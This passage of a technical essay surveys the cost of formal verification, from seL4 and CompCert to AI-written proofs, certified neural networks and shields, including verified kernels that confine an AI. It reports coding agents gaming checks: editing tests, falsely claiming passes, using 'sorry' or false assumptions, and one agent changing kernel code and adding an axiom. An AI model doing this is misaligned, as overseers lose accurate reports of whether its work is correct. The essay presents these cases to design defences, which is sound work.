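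The seL4 result is a tougher test, since the speed of messages between programs matters more than anything else in a microkernel and the rival used hand-written assembly code. The verified kernel needed 10% more cycles. An unoptimised C version of the same operation in the rival kernel took 756 cycles, so careful optimisation mattered far more than whether anyone had proved the code correct. (In 2009 the fast version of seL4's message code, then at 224 cycles, was still outside the proof. The team verified it later.)

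The speed penalty for using CompCert, a verified compiler, depends on how the user would otherwise compile the code. An ordinary software company would normally turn on GCC's optimisations, and would lose about 12% in speed by switching to CompCert. But Leroy notes that makers of safety-critical software sometimes turn all optimisations off so that people can review the machine code by hand. For them, switching to CompCert roughly doubles the speed.

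Fisher and colleagues argue that verified code isn't intrinsically slower. Programmers usually speed up software by writing special routines for common cases, called *fast paths*. Each one needs its own proof, so researchers stop adding them once performance is good enough. IronFleet's developers gave much the same explanation for why their replication library was slower, and also cited the difficulty of proving things about data that a program modifies in place. If this is right, much of the slowdown comes from the labour that proofs require, and making proofs easier to write would reduce both.

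A proof can also make code faster by showing that a run-time check is unnecessary. In the battery program, suppose there is a proof that another part of the system never sends more than nine offers or an offer above 10 MWh. The charge then can't exceed 90 MWh, so the programmer can delete the test. Similarly, before seL4 reuses memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole system would be slow, but a chain of invariants shows that one local pointer comparison is enough.

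A proof can make run-time safety checks unnecessary, but the toolchain has to remove them. IronFleet's programs compile to C#, which adds these checks even where Dafny has already proved that they cannot fail.

### Repairing a proof after a change

People rarely leave software alone for long, and a change to the code can invalidate its proof. Klein and colleagues kept track of several changes to seL4:

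| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | small | small, roughly in proportion |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | under 5% of the code base | about 1 person-year |

The third change modified 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%. Re-verification took about 32% of the time the team had previously spent on proofs. The last change was much smaller but took 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The change added permissions that the kernel created on the fly and deleted after one use. The team had to prove that the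 old conditions still held on many new paths through the code, and in some cases they didn't.

The work needed to repair a proof depends on how many invariants a change disturbs, and the number of edited lines can be a poor guide to that. A company that redesigns its product every few months would have to repeat this work each time, and either delay the release until the proof was repaired or ship the new version without one.

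Proof assistants make repairs easier because they re-run old proofs and show which steps fail. The seL4 proof has been maintained through years of change. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists extensions to several hardware platforms and many new kernel features since 2009. Fisher and colleagues put the proof at 480,000 lines in 2017, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines, so there is also more proof to maintain.

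### Bugs that the proofs prevented

In return, developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Before the seL4 team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten code updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Commercial testing is more thorough than a few student projects and would presumably have caught more than a tenth of the total.

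John Regehr, a programming language researcher, built a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, and by 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various compilers. CompCert had some too, but they were in its unverified front end and its hardware model, both of which Leroy had assumed to be correct. After about six years of processor time, the tool had found no case where the verified middle of the compiler produced wrong code.

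In HACMS, professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the rebuild. Before it, they took over the quadcopter in flight. After the first phase, they couldn't break in remotely, even with six weeks and all the source code. In the second phase, the quadcopter ran seL4 with an ordinary Linux system in a separate compartment, and the hackers got full administrator access to Linux. They destroyed the camera software running there but couldn't disrupt the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

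None of these teams estimated how much money they saved by avoiding defects. Fisher and colleagues say this is hard to do for security, because the losses depend on what an intelligent attacker chooses to do. They mention a 2015 attack on a Jeep that led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. If we assume each recalled vehicle cost the maker even $20, the recall would have cost $28 million. Twenty-five person-years of proof work at $200,000 each would cost $5 million. That work might not have prevented the recall, but a manufacturer with a million cars on the road could reasonably pay for some verification.

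### When the behaviour is learned

The developers of these programs could write down what each one should do. The specification for IronFleet's database, for example, is 34 lines long. Nobody can write a specification, even a much longer one, that defines a good answer from a language model.

A second difficulty is that invariants record design decisions, such as that every object in memory has a reference to it somewhere, which the programmers can usually explain, whereas nobody designed the weights of a trained network. Fisher and colleagues also advise against verifying existing code, because it's much easier to develop a program and its proof together, and a trained network is already finished. Proofs about networks therefore rely on different methods with different costs, so a rate in person-years per thousand lines has no obvious meaning for them.

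The figures apply more directly to the ordinary software around an AI, such as the operating system it runs on, the shield that filters its actions and the checker for its proofs. The Linux compartment in HACMS is a good analogy. Nobody proved anything about the software inside, and the attackers could run whatever they liked there, but the verified kernel still contained it. The quadcopter later got a verified geofence, which overrides its other software to keep it within a set area. If a few thousand lines of verified code can confine an AI in the same way, the work could take some tens of person-years, and many systems could share the result.

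But a kernel can only enforce rules about memory and messages. If the AI has permission to charge the battery, the kernel will deliver its charging orders even when they are ruinous. Blocking those orders requires a specification of acceptable charging and a model of how the battery responds, and the person-years reported in this section did not include work on either.

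## How far AI proof writing lowers the cost

Most of the labour in those projects went into proofs, and language models can now write proofs like these.

### A loop in which only the checker decides

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the name *vericoding* for having a model write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their procedure is a loop:

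1. The model receives a specification with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script rejects the answer if it contains a known trick for getting round the proof checker.
4. The proof checker examines the completed file and either accepts it or returns error messages.
5. If either check fails, the model gets the errors and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

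For the eight-bit battery program, a model might first propose the faulty test that lets the battery overfill. The checker would report that the sum could overflow. The model could then submit the corrected test with its invariant, which the checker would accept.

A proof written by an AI model gives the same guarantee as one written by a person, because the same checker checks both. Incorrect proof attempts only waste computing time. If the model never finds a proof for a safe program, that program is wrongly rejected.

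Tests offer less protection than proofs against an untrustworthy author. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) notes that coding agents sometimes change the tests, write code that handles only the tested cases, or claim that tests have passed when they haven't.

Models can use similar tricks to get past a proof checker. In the proof assistant Lean, `sorry` marks a skipped step. In Dafny, assuming something false makes everything else provable. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues therefore stop the model from editing the specification and search its answers for the other tricks. The guarantee depends on these precautions as well as the checker.

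### The price of a small verified program

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models up to five attempts on most tasks. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The Lean tasks included two earlier benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, on which the models solved 25% and 8%.

Those scores are now out of date. In May 2026 Yao revisited 423 of the Lean tasks, including all 189 from VERINA. He left out CLEVER and other sets whose specifications came from sources such as informal code or documentation. Under the 2025 procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the 423, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%.

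Yao then let the model reason before answering, refer to its earlier attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful results.

| Procedure with GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved | Cost of all 423 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 loop, five attempts | 24.6% | $23.57 | 23 cents |
| New procedure, up to 10 model calls | 60.3% | $65.06 | 26 cents |
| New procedure, up to 50 model calls | 95.0% | about $130 | about 33 cents |

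The costs per solved task are calculated from Yao's figures, and the $130 estimate assumes the average price per token stayed the same. Real bills would be somewhat higher, because Yao counts repeated reading of earlier text as free. But even 33 cents buys only about 12 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

GPT-5.4, only a mid-tier model at the time, solved 96.3% of the VERINA tasks, and Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated. With the same 50 calls, the weaker models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 57% and 38%.

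Allowing more calls helped most on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, as used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls and 50 after 35, so its score at 20 calls was far below what it could reach.

These results cover small programs. Bursuc and colleagues say their tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the model receives a finished specification. Dalek Bench is closer to ordinary engineering because it asks models to complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses it alongside the vericoding benchmark for that reason.

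### An operating system in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system from MIT. This is the best test so far of AI proof writing on a whole system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

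The theorem is about the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of the processor, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It covers several processor cores working at once, interrupts, the boot code and power failures. It doesn't show that programs keep making progress, or that one program can't leak data to another.

The project took 102 days, including the time needed to build the verification framework. If both authors had worked on nothing else, that would be 0.56 person-years, or about 0.08 person-years per thousand lines of kernel code. The seL4 proof and its tools took 20 person-years, or 2.7 per thousand lines. Labour per line fell by a factor of roughly 30.

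That comparison is rough. Xv6 comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's own research group, and they could build on methods and hardware models that the seL4 team didn't have in 2009. But unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed with verification in mind.

The paper reports 6,058 prompts and 2,153 hours of agent work, at a cost of under $3,000. At $200,000 a person-year, the researchers' time would have cost up to $112,000, so even large savings on the agents would hardly change the total.

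Other large projects in 2026 also spent little on the AI itself. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, written for less than one cent per line. Although this is mathematics rather than software, it shows how cheap proof writing has become at scale.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed agents that produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor design that he sent for manufacture. The degree of verification varied. In the first chip design he submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from descriptions checked in Lean, and the rest came from code that agents wrote in an ordinary hardware language.

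| Project | Size | Time | Reported spending | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of code, 1.6 million of proof | 102 days | under $3,000 | two systems researchers |
| Poincaré conjecture | 3.2 million lines of Lean | just over two weeks, after preparation that began in May | about $25,000 for AI subscriptions and servers | three engineers and a group of mathematicians |
| Hickey's compiler, software and chip | about 16,000 lines of Lean for the compiler and software | five weeks | consumer AI subscriptions | one formal-methods specialist |

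The people in charge were specialists, and none of the spending figures includes their salaries. Hickey reports on his own work and doesn't claim others could repeat it.

AI-written proofs are also very long. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with 23 for seL4. Nobody needs to read them, but a computer has to re-check them after changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich repeatedly asked agents to make the proofs faster to check, and the agents often did this by spelling out steps that a human expert would leave to automation. A team that inherits such a proof will probably need AI to maintain it.

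### What the agents couldn't do alone

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at proving clearly stated claims but poor at choosing useful abstractions. For the file system, the agents described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile. They could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them introduce abstractions for files and directories.

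When the researchers didn't fully understand a problem, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas and definitions without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then threw the work away and wrote a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts.

In one case, an agent trying to prove a function correct missed a bug in the kernel. It changed the kernel's code and added an *axiom*, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. To guard against this, an automatic build lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

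Changing specifications took longer than anything else because many proofs relied on them. The specifications repeatedly turned out to be too weak during the proof of what happens when a user types a simple command, and each round of corrections took about an hour.

Agents could help with some of this design work. One had spent two days on a plan for the disk cache that kept running into new problems. The researchers had two more agents review the plan, and after about ten exchanges over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in roughly two hours.

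The same pattern appeared in mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a proof in quantum complexity theory, reports that the main bottleneck moves from proving lemmas to keeping the formal statements faithful to the original mathematics. Agents kept finding new ways to pass local checks without doing the intended work.

### Why proofs that cost 100 times less don't make software 100 times cheaper

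Suppose a verified program costs 100 units, of which proof writing takes 80 and specification and review take 20. If AI makes the proofs 100 times cheaper, the new total is:

20 + 80 ÷ 100 = 20.8

The program's cost then falls from 100 to 20.8, a 4.8-fold reduction. Even free proofs would reduce it only fivefold. Halving the work on specification and review would help more than any further improvement in proof writing, because it would lower the cost to 10.8, a 9.3-fold reduction from the original.

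The general formula, where p is the share of the cost that gets cheaper and s is the factor by which it does, is:

overall reduction = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

The 80% is an assumption. If the total fell thirtyfold, as the rough comparison between xv6 and seL4 suggests, the part that AI didn't speed up was at most about 3% of the original cost. So either specification and review were a small part of the cost of verifying a kernel, or the agents made them cheaper too. Both are plausible, since the seL4 team spent much of its time finding and proving invariants, and agents drafted many of the intermediate specifications for xv6.

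People also don't have to review every specification. In the xv6 project, each function has its own specification, and the final theorem depends on all of them fitting together. If an agent writes one that is too weak for the rest of the proof, the checker rejects the final theorem. The authors therefore mainly have to check that the final theorem and the hardware model are right. The theorem is fairly easy to understand, since it describes what the screen may show after a user types certain commands.

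### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

A theorem can also be *vacuous*, or true without covering the cases that matter. One of the xv6 theorems was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every crash, so it didn't cover the files that were on the disk when the computer crashed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the authors hadn't read in full. They discovered it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that everything was finished.

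A specification can also be too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

The battery specification has the same weakness, because a program that rejects every offer satisfies it by never letting the charge exceed 90%. The owner would soon notice a battery that never charges. Omitting a hazard from a safety specification is more dangerous. If the specification left out the 10% lower limit, the checker could approve a program that drains the battery, and perhaps nobody would notice until the cells were damaged.

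Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but software can help find mistakes. One method changes the answers in examples known to be correct and checks whether the specification rejects the changed versions. For instance, if an empty battery receives offers of 30 and 20 MWh, the final charge should be 50 MWh. The specification also accepts 0, so it doesn't require the program to charge the battery. In one evaluation, this kind of test found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

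Another approach is to ask the user about examples on which possible programs give different results. In a study Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with one such tool, TiCoder, and 40% of the time without it. The tasks were small, and it is harder to write examples that cover everything a power grid must never do.

Hickey asks his agents to restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the restatement. A reader can then trust the simpler version without understanding every definition behind the original. This makes review easier, but the reader still has to notice if something important is missing.

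Evidence on how often AI-written specifications fail is limited. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen solved tasks for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations, mostly from one formal language into another. Some of the weak specifications came from the original human-written sources, and newer models may translate better.

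If that rate still held, about a quarter of the verified programs would have a valid proof of something other than what the original author intended. Replacing them would cost 33 cents each, but identifying them would be expensive because they all pass the checker.

Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection of Java projects. Such imperfect specifications are useful when the alternative is no specification, but they fall far short of what a safety guarantee requires.

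### Will verification become routine?

Bursuc and colleagues can imagine compilers that verify programs as a final step, with people writing only the specifications. ARIA's move towards open-source proof tools relies on a similar expectation that AI will make verification much cheaper.

Hickey goes further and argues that verification makes AI-written software cheaper to produce, because nobody can carefully read code as fast as AI writes it. If the alternative is paying people to review all the code, verification could save money overall. He reports that the proof checker and his agents' reviews of one another caught more than 250 design errors in two weeks. He doesn't compare this with a team using ordinary tests and code review, so the size of any saving is unknown.

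Lahiri sees the specification as the main bottleneck. On this view, easier proof writing helps only where people can say precisely what they want, and the available time of people who can do that well becomes the limit. The large projects of 2026 aren't yet evidence against this, because experts led them.

Evidence from maintenance partly supports both sides. The xv6 theorem is about the compiled kernel, so even a small edit can move instructions and break proofs throughout the system. Each time, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, work that Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt human proof engineers would want to do. But they also found agents much better at writing new specifications and proofs than at revising old ones. Agents can therefore already handle changes that leave the requirements alone with little human effort, but they still need close supervision when the requirements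 change.

The optimistic forecast is most convincing for software with a short, stable specification that many systems can share, such as a kernel or geofence that confines an AI. A company that keeps redesigning its product would benefit less because, even if AI repaired the proofs, people would still have to decide what each new version should do and check that the specification matches.

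## Accuracy lost when a neural network is trained to be provable

A trained network has no invariants for a program proof to use, so researchers instead prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. For the battery controller, the region might be every price and forecast combined with a charge between 85 and 90 MWh. The forbidden outputs would be orders that take the charge past 90 MWh.

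Most published measurements come from image recognition, where researchers try to prove a property called *local robustness*. The network must give the same correct label to every picture that differs from a given photo by at most ε at each pixel. A proof covers only that photo and that ε, not fog, rain or a sticker on a road sign. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American workshop, notes growing concern that attacks based on small pixel changes are too narrow and artificial.

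### Exact search and quick bounds

Most networks in this research use *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which a solver can check easily. An exact verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, neuron by neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

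Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that neural network verification is NP-complete by translating logic puzzles into questions about networks (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. They tested 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Answering a question about one of these networks took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

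*Interval bound propagation* is much faster. It calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If each input xᵢ lies within rᵢ of a central value, then the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ lies within this distance of its own central value:

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂

If the final range contains no forbidden output, the proof is complete. But the range can be much too wide. Suppose two parts of a network both compute the same number x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2, and so a range of [−2, 2], because the method treats the two numbers as independent.

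The errors from interval bounds build up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds with intervals in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The output bounds moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

Tighter methods such as CROWN write each bound as a linear function of the original input, so x − x cancels. They need more computation and memory. If the bounds are still inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates bounds for each one. This is called *branch and bound*.

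### Training for tight bounds

A network can resist every attack tried against it and still be almost impossible to prove robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested a network trained with *adversarial training*, which searches for the small changes to an image that do the most harm and trains the network on them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos of ten kinds of object, a strong attack failed on 72.4% of the test images. But a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten it tried.

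*Certified training* uses the bounds during training. For each image, it calculates the worst outputs that the intervals allow and penalises the network as if it had produced them. The network learns weights that give narrow intervals, which makes proofs easier to find.

The penalty applies to loose bounds as well as real weaknesses. Interval widths grow with the absolute size of the weights, so training favours small weights. It also penalises comparisons between two features computed from the same pixels, even when most of the uncertainty would cancel. This rules out some functions that would be both accurate and robust.

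Tighter bounds ought to fix this, but in practice the loosest ones train best. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the training problem easier. Recent methods keep the intervals but give them less weight:

training loss = α × loss from intervals + (1 − α) × loss from attacks

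Even a small α has a large effect. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on a harder set of images. As they lowered α, accuracy on unaltered images rose steadily, while the share of images with a proof rose at first and then collapsed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Two sets of results from 2026 show the state of the art. Melis and colleagues trained a network to imitate their adversarially trained one while keeping its intervals narrow. The other set comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, in which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report on an annual contest that included several new certified networks. The last column counts images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

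| Network | Change allowed per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, adversarial training only | 2/255 | 88.7% | none of ten tried |
| Melis and colleagues, certified training | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| VNN-COMP, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| VNN-COMP, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Melis and colleagues, adversarial training only | 8/255 | 73.6% | none of ten tried |
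| Melis and colleagues, certified training | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| VNN-COMP, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| SortNet, a specialised design | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Large networks with ordinary training classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A fairer baseline is a network of the same design as the certified ones. The closest to this in Melis and colleagues' experiments is a network trained only on unaltered images to copy another network's answers, which scored 89.9%.

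Compared with that baseline, robustness to changes of 2/255 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Provability lowers it by another nine points in Melis and colleagues' network, or five in the better VNN-COMP network. At 8/255, robustness alone lowers accuracy by about 16 points, and provability by another 16 to 20.

If every correct label is worth the same, the standard VNN-COMP networks have a penalty of 7% at 2/255 and 36% at 8/255. A guaranteed-safe system that could act only on proved answers would have a larger penalty, about 27% and 61% respectively. The proof shows only that small changes to the input won't alter the label. The label may still be wrong, and nobody has the correct answer to check it against at run time.

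Certified training lowers accuracy but nearly eliminates false rejections, which are images that the network classifies correctly and robustly but the verifier fails to prove. With perturbations of up to 2/255, Melis and colleagues' certified network withstood a strong attack on 68.4% of images, and the verifier proved 65.1%. False rejections therefore made up at most about 3.3% of images. For the adversarially trained network, that share could be as high as 72%.

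Published accuracy figures are probably too high. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse.

The proofs also take a lot of computing. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 verification queries on six certified networks, of which 2,994 were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Those attempts alone took over 830 hours. For the wider network at 2/255, the verifier could not resolve 14.3% of images, so the network's proved accuracy could be as high as 74.6% with unlimited time.

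### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* works with networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a label wins with probability at least p, which is above one half, no change to the input smaller than this distance can alter the result:

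radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The radius limits the overall distance between two images instead of the change at each pixel, so the results can't be compared directly with those in the table.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the system estimates it from samples. If every noisy copy gets the same label and we accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong, the radius is 1.5σ with 100 evaluations, 2.5σ with 1,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000. Using 1,000 times as much computation therefore multiplies the radius by only about 2.5.

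Gundlach and colleagues estimated that AI prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a decision that requires 100 evaluations would fall to today's price of one evaluation in two to three years, and a decision that requires 100,000 would take five to seven. De Palma notes that the guarantee is also only probabilistic. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid, a system that makes a million decisions a day could issue up to 1,000 invalid certificates a day on average.

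### From competition networks to language models

VNN-COMP is the best evidence of how large a network current verifiers can handle. In 2026, each tool ran on a single rented machine, and most teams chose one with a graphics processor.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated quadcopter stable | 275 | about 27 seconds on average |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
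| Advising aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Labelling images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds |
| Labelling images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds |
| Labelling large photos with VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. However, the people who propose the questions choose networks and input regions that current tools have some chance of handling. For example, some questions about VGG-16 let only a single pixel vary.

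Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI is reducing the labour of writing verifiers as well as proofs. But verifiers can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every positive verdict, so that users would have to trust only a small proof checker instead of a large verifier, as they do now.

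Language models are far larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify. The transformers in the image-labelling task have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them for verification. These transformers label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

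The number of possible inputs may be a bigger obstacle than a language model's size, because a useful guarantee would cover all the text the model might receive. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments. A verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case, so a practical proof needs a set of texts whose structure the verifier can use.

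One could instead limit how strongly the output responds to any change in the input. The same paper argues that such limits make a model less capable, because they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a transformer needs to follow an algorithm. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, so a good model has to respond strongly to it.

The sentence task in the competition avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on the transformer itself, at the scale of early models such as BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Normalisation steps limit the size of the numbers passing through them, which lets the verifier narrow its bounds again at every layer. The method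 still covers only small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works may let researchers prove more about it with less computation. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists, rather than to guarantee every answer.

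The simplest proof runs the network on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, but lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 require 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. For example, if the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can check each step separately and bound its error.

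Short proofs usually give weaker bounds, because they replace details of the network with worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so researchers can also use proofs to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends doing so.

Wu and colleagues (2024) later studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

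The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained network's weights deviate slightly from any simple explanation, and a worst-case proof must assume that these deviations all shift the output in the same harmful direction. The assumed errors compound as the proof combines the network's parts. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, but that would give up the guarantee.

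### Controllers that come with a certificate

Controllers are smaller than language models, but they act repeatedly, so a proof about a single output isn't enough. Engineers can train a second network, a *neural certificate*, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If this number changes in the right way at each step, the controller is safe over its whole run. There are several kinds:

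- A *Lyapunov function* is lowest at the target state and falls at every step elsewhere. It shows that the system settles at the target.
- A *barrier function* is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero at the start. If no step takes it from zero or below to a positive value, the system never becomes unsafe.
- A *reach-avoid supermartingale* deals with random disturbances. It is never negative, starts at 1 or less, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. If it is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the chance of entering one first is at most 1 in 100.

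The last kind gives the sort of probability bound that a safety specification often asks for.

Training uses sampled states, and the verifier then checks the conditions everywhere in a region. If it finds a state that violates them, the engineers can add that state to the training data and repeat the process.

The systems are still small. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks, which include the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics, have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. A quadcopter moving in three dimensions has twelve variables, which would give 10²⁴ cells. Verifiers avoid a uniform grid where they can, but the computation they need can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

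The quadcopter in the competition moves in only two dimensions and has six variables. To make verification easier, its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

Neither benchmark compares a certified controller's return with that of an uncertified one, so neither measures the penalty. Engineers who certify an existing controller without changing it lose no return within the certified region. The penalty arises when they retrain the controller to make it easier to certify, or when the certificate covers only part of its safe operating range. For example, if a 100 MWh battery can safely hold between 10 and 90 MWh but the certificate covers only 15 to 85, the owner loses an eighth of the usable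 capacity. Engineers can instead check each action at run time.

### Is the loss inherent?

The task doesn't seem to force a loss of accuracy. People still recognise a photo after a change of 8/255, which is about 3% of a pixel's brightness range. There is therefore a way to label these images that is both accurate and robust, even if current training methods don't produce it.

In principle, networks that are provable with intervals can approximate the same functions as other networks, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). But the known construction probably needs an exponentially large network, so the result is only weak evidence that a network small enough to build could do the same.

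Progress at 2/255 suggests that much of the loss comes from the training methods. In results Kaulen and colleagues collected, interval training in 2021 gave 66.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.9% proved accuracy. The standard VNN-COMP network of 2026 reaches 83.5% and 66.0%. Some of the improvement comes from better tuning alone. Kaulen and colleagues raised both measures by more than five points just by retuning a method from 2020.

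At 8/255, progress on proved accuracy has almost stopped. Interval training gave 35.0% in 2021, and the best ReLU networks in the table are still below 36%. SortNet, which has a different design, reaches 40.4%, so this isn't a hard limit. A network's actual robustness also limits its proved accuracy. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attacks on just 42% of images, so even a perfect verifier couldn't certify more than that.

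For small image classifiers, I think most of the accuracy loss comes from current methods, and better training and designs could recover much of it. For large language models, nobody has shown that certified training works, and even with better bounds we would still have to work out which outputs to forbid.

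## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield, such as the battery safeguard described earlier, checks each action at run time and blocks or replaces any that might leave no safe way to continue. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the surroundings and a safety rule.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use a shield. It can act before the agent (the learning system) chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a trained network that won't be retrained.

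### Computing a shield for a water tank

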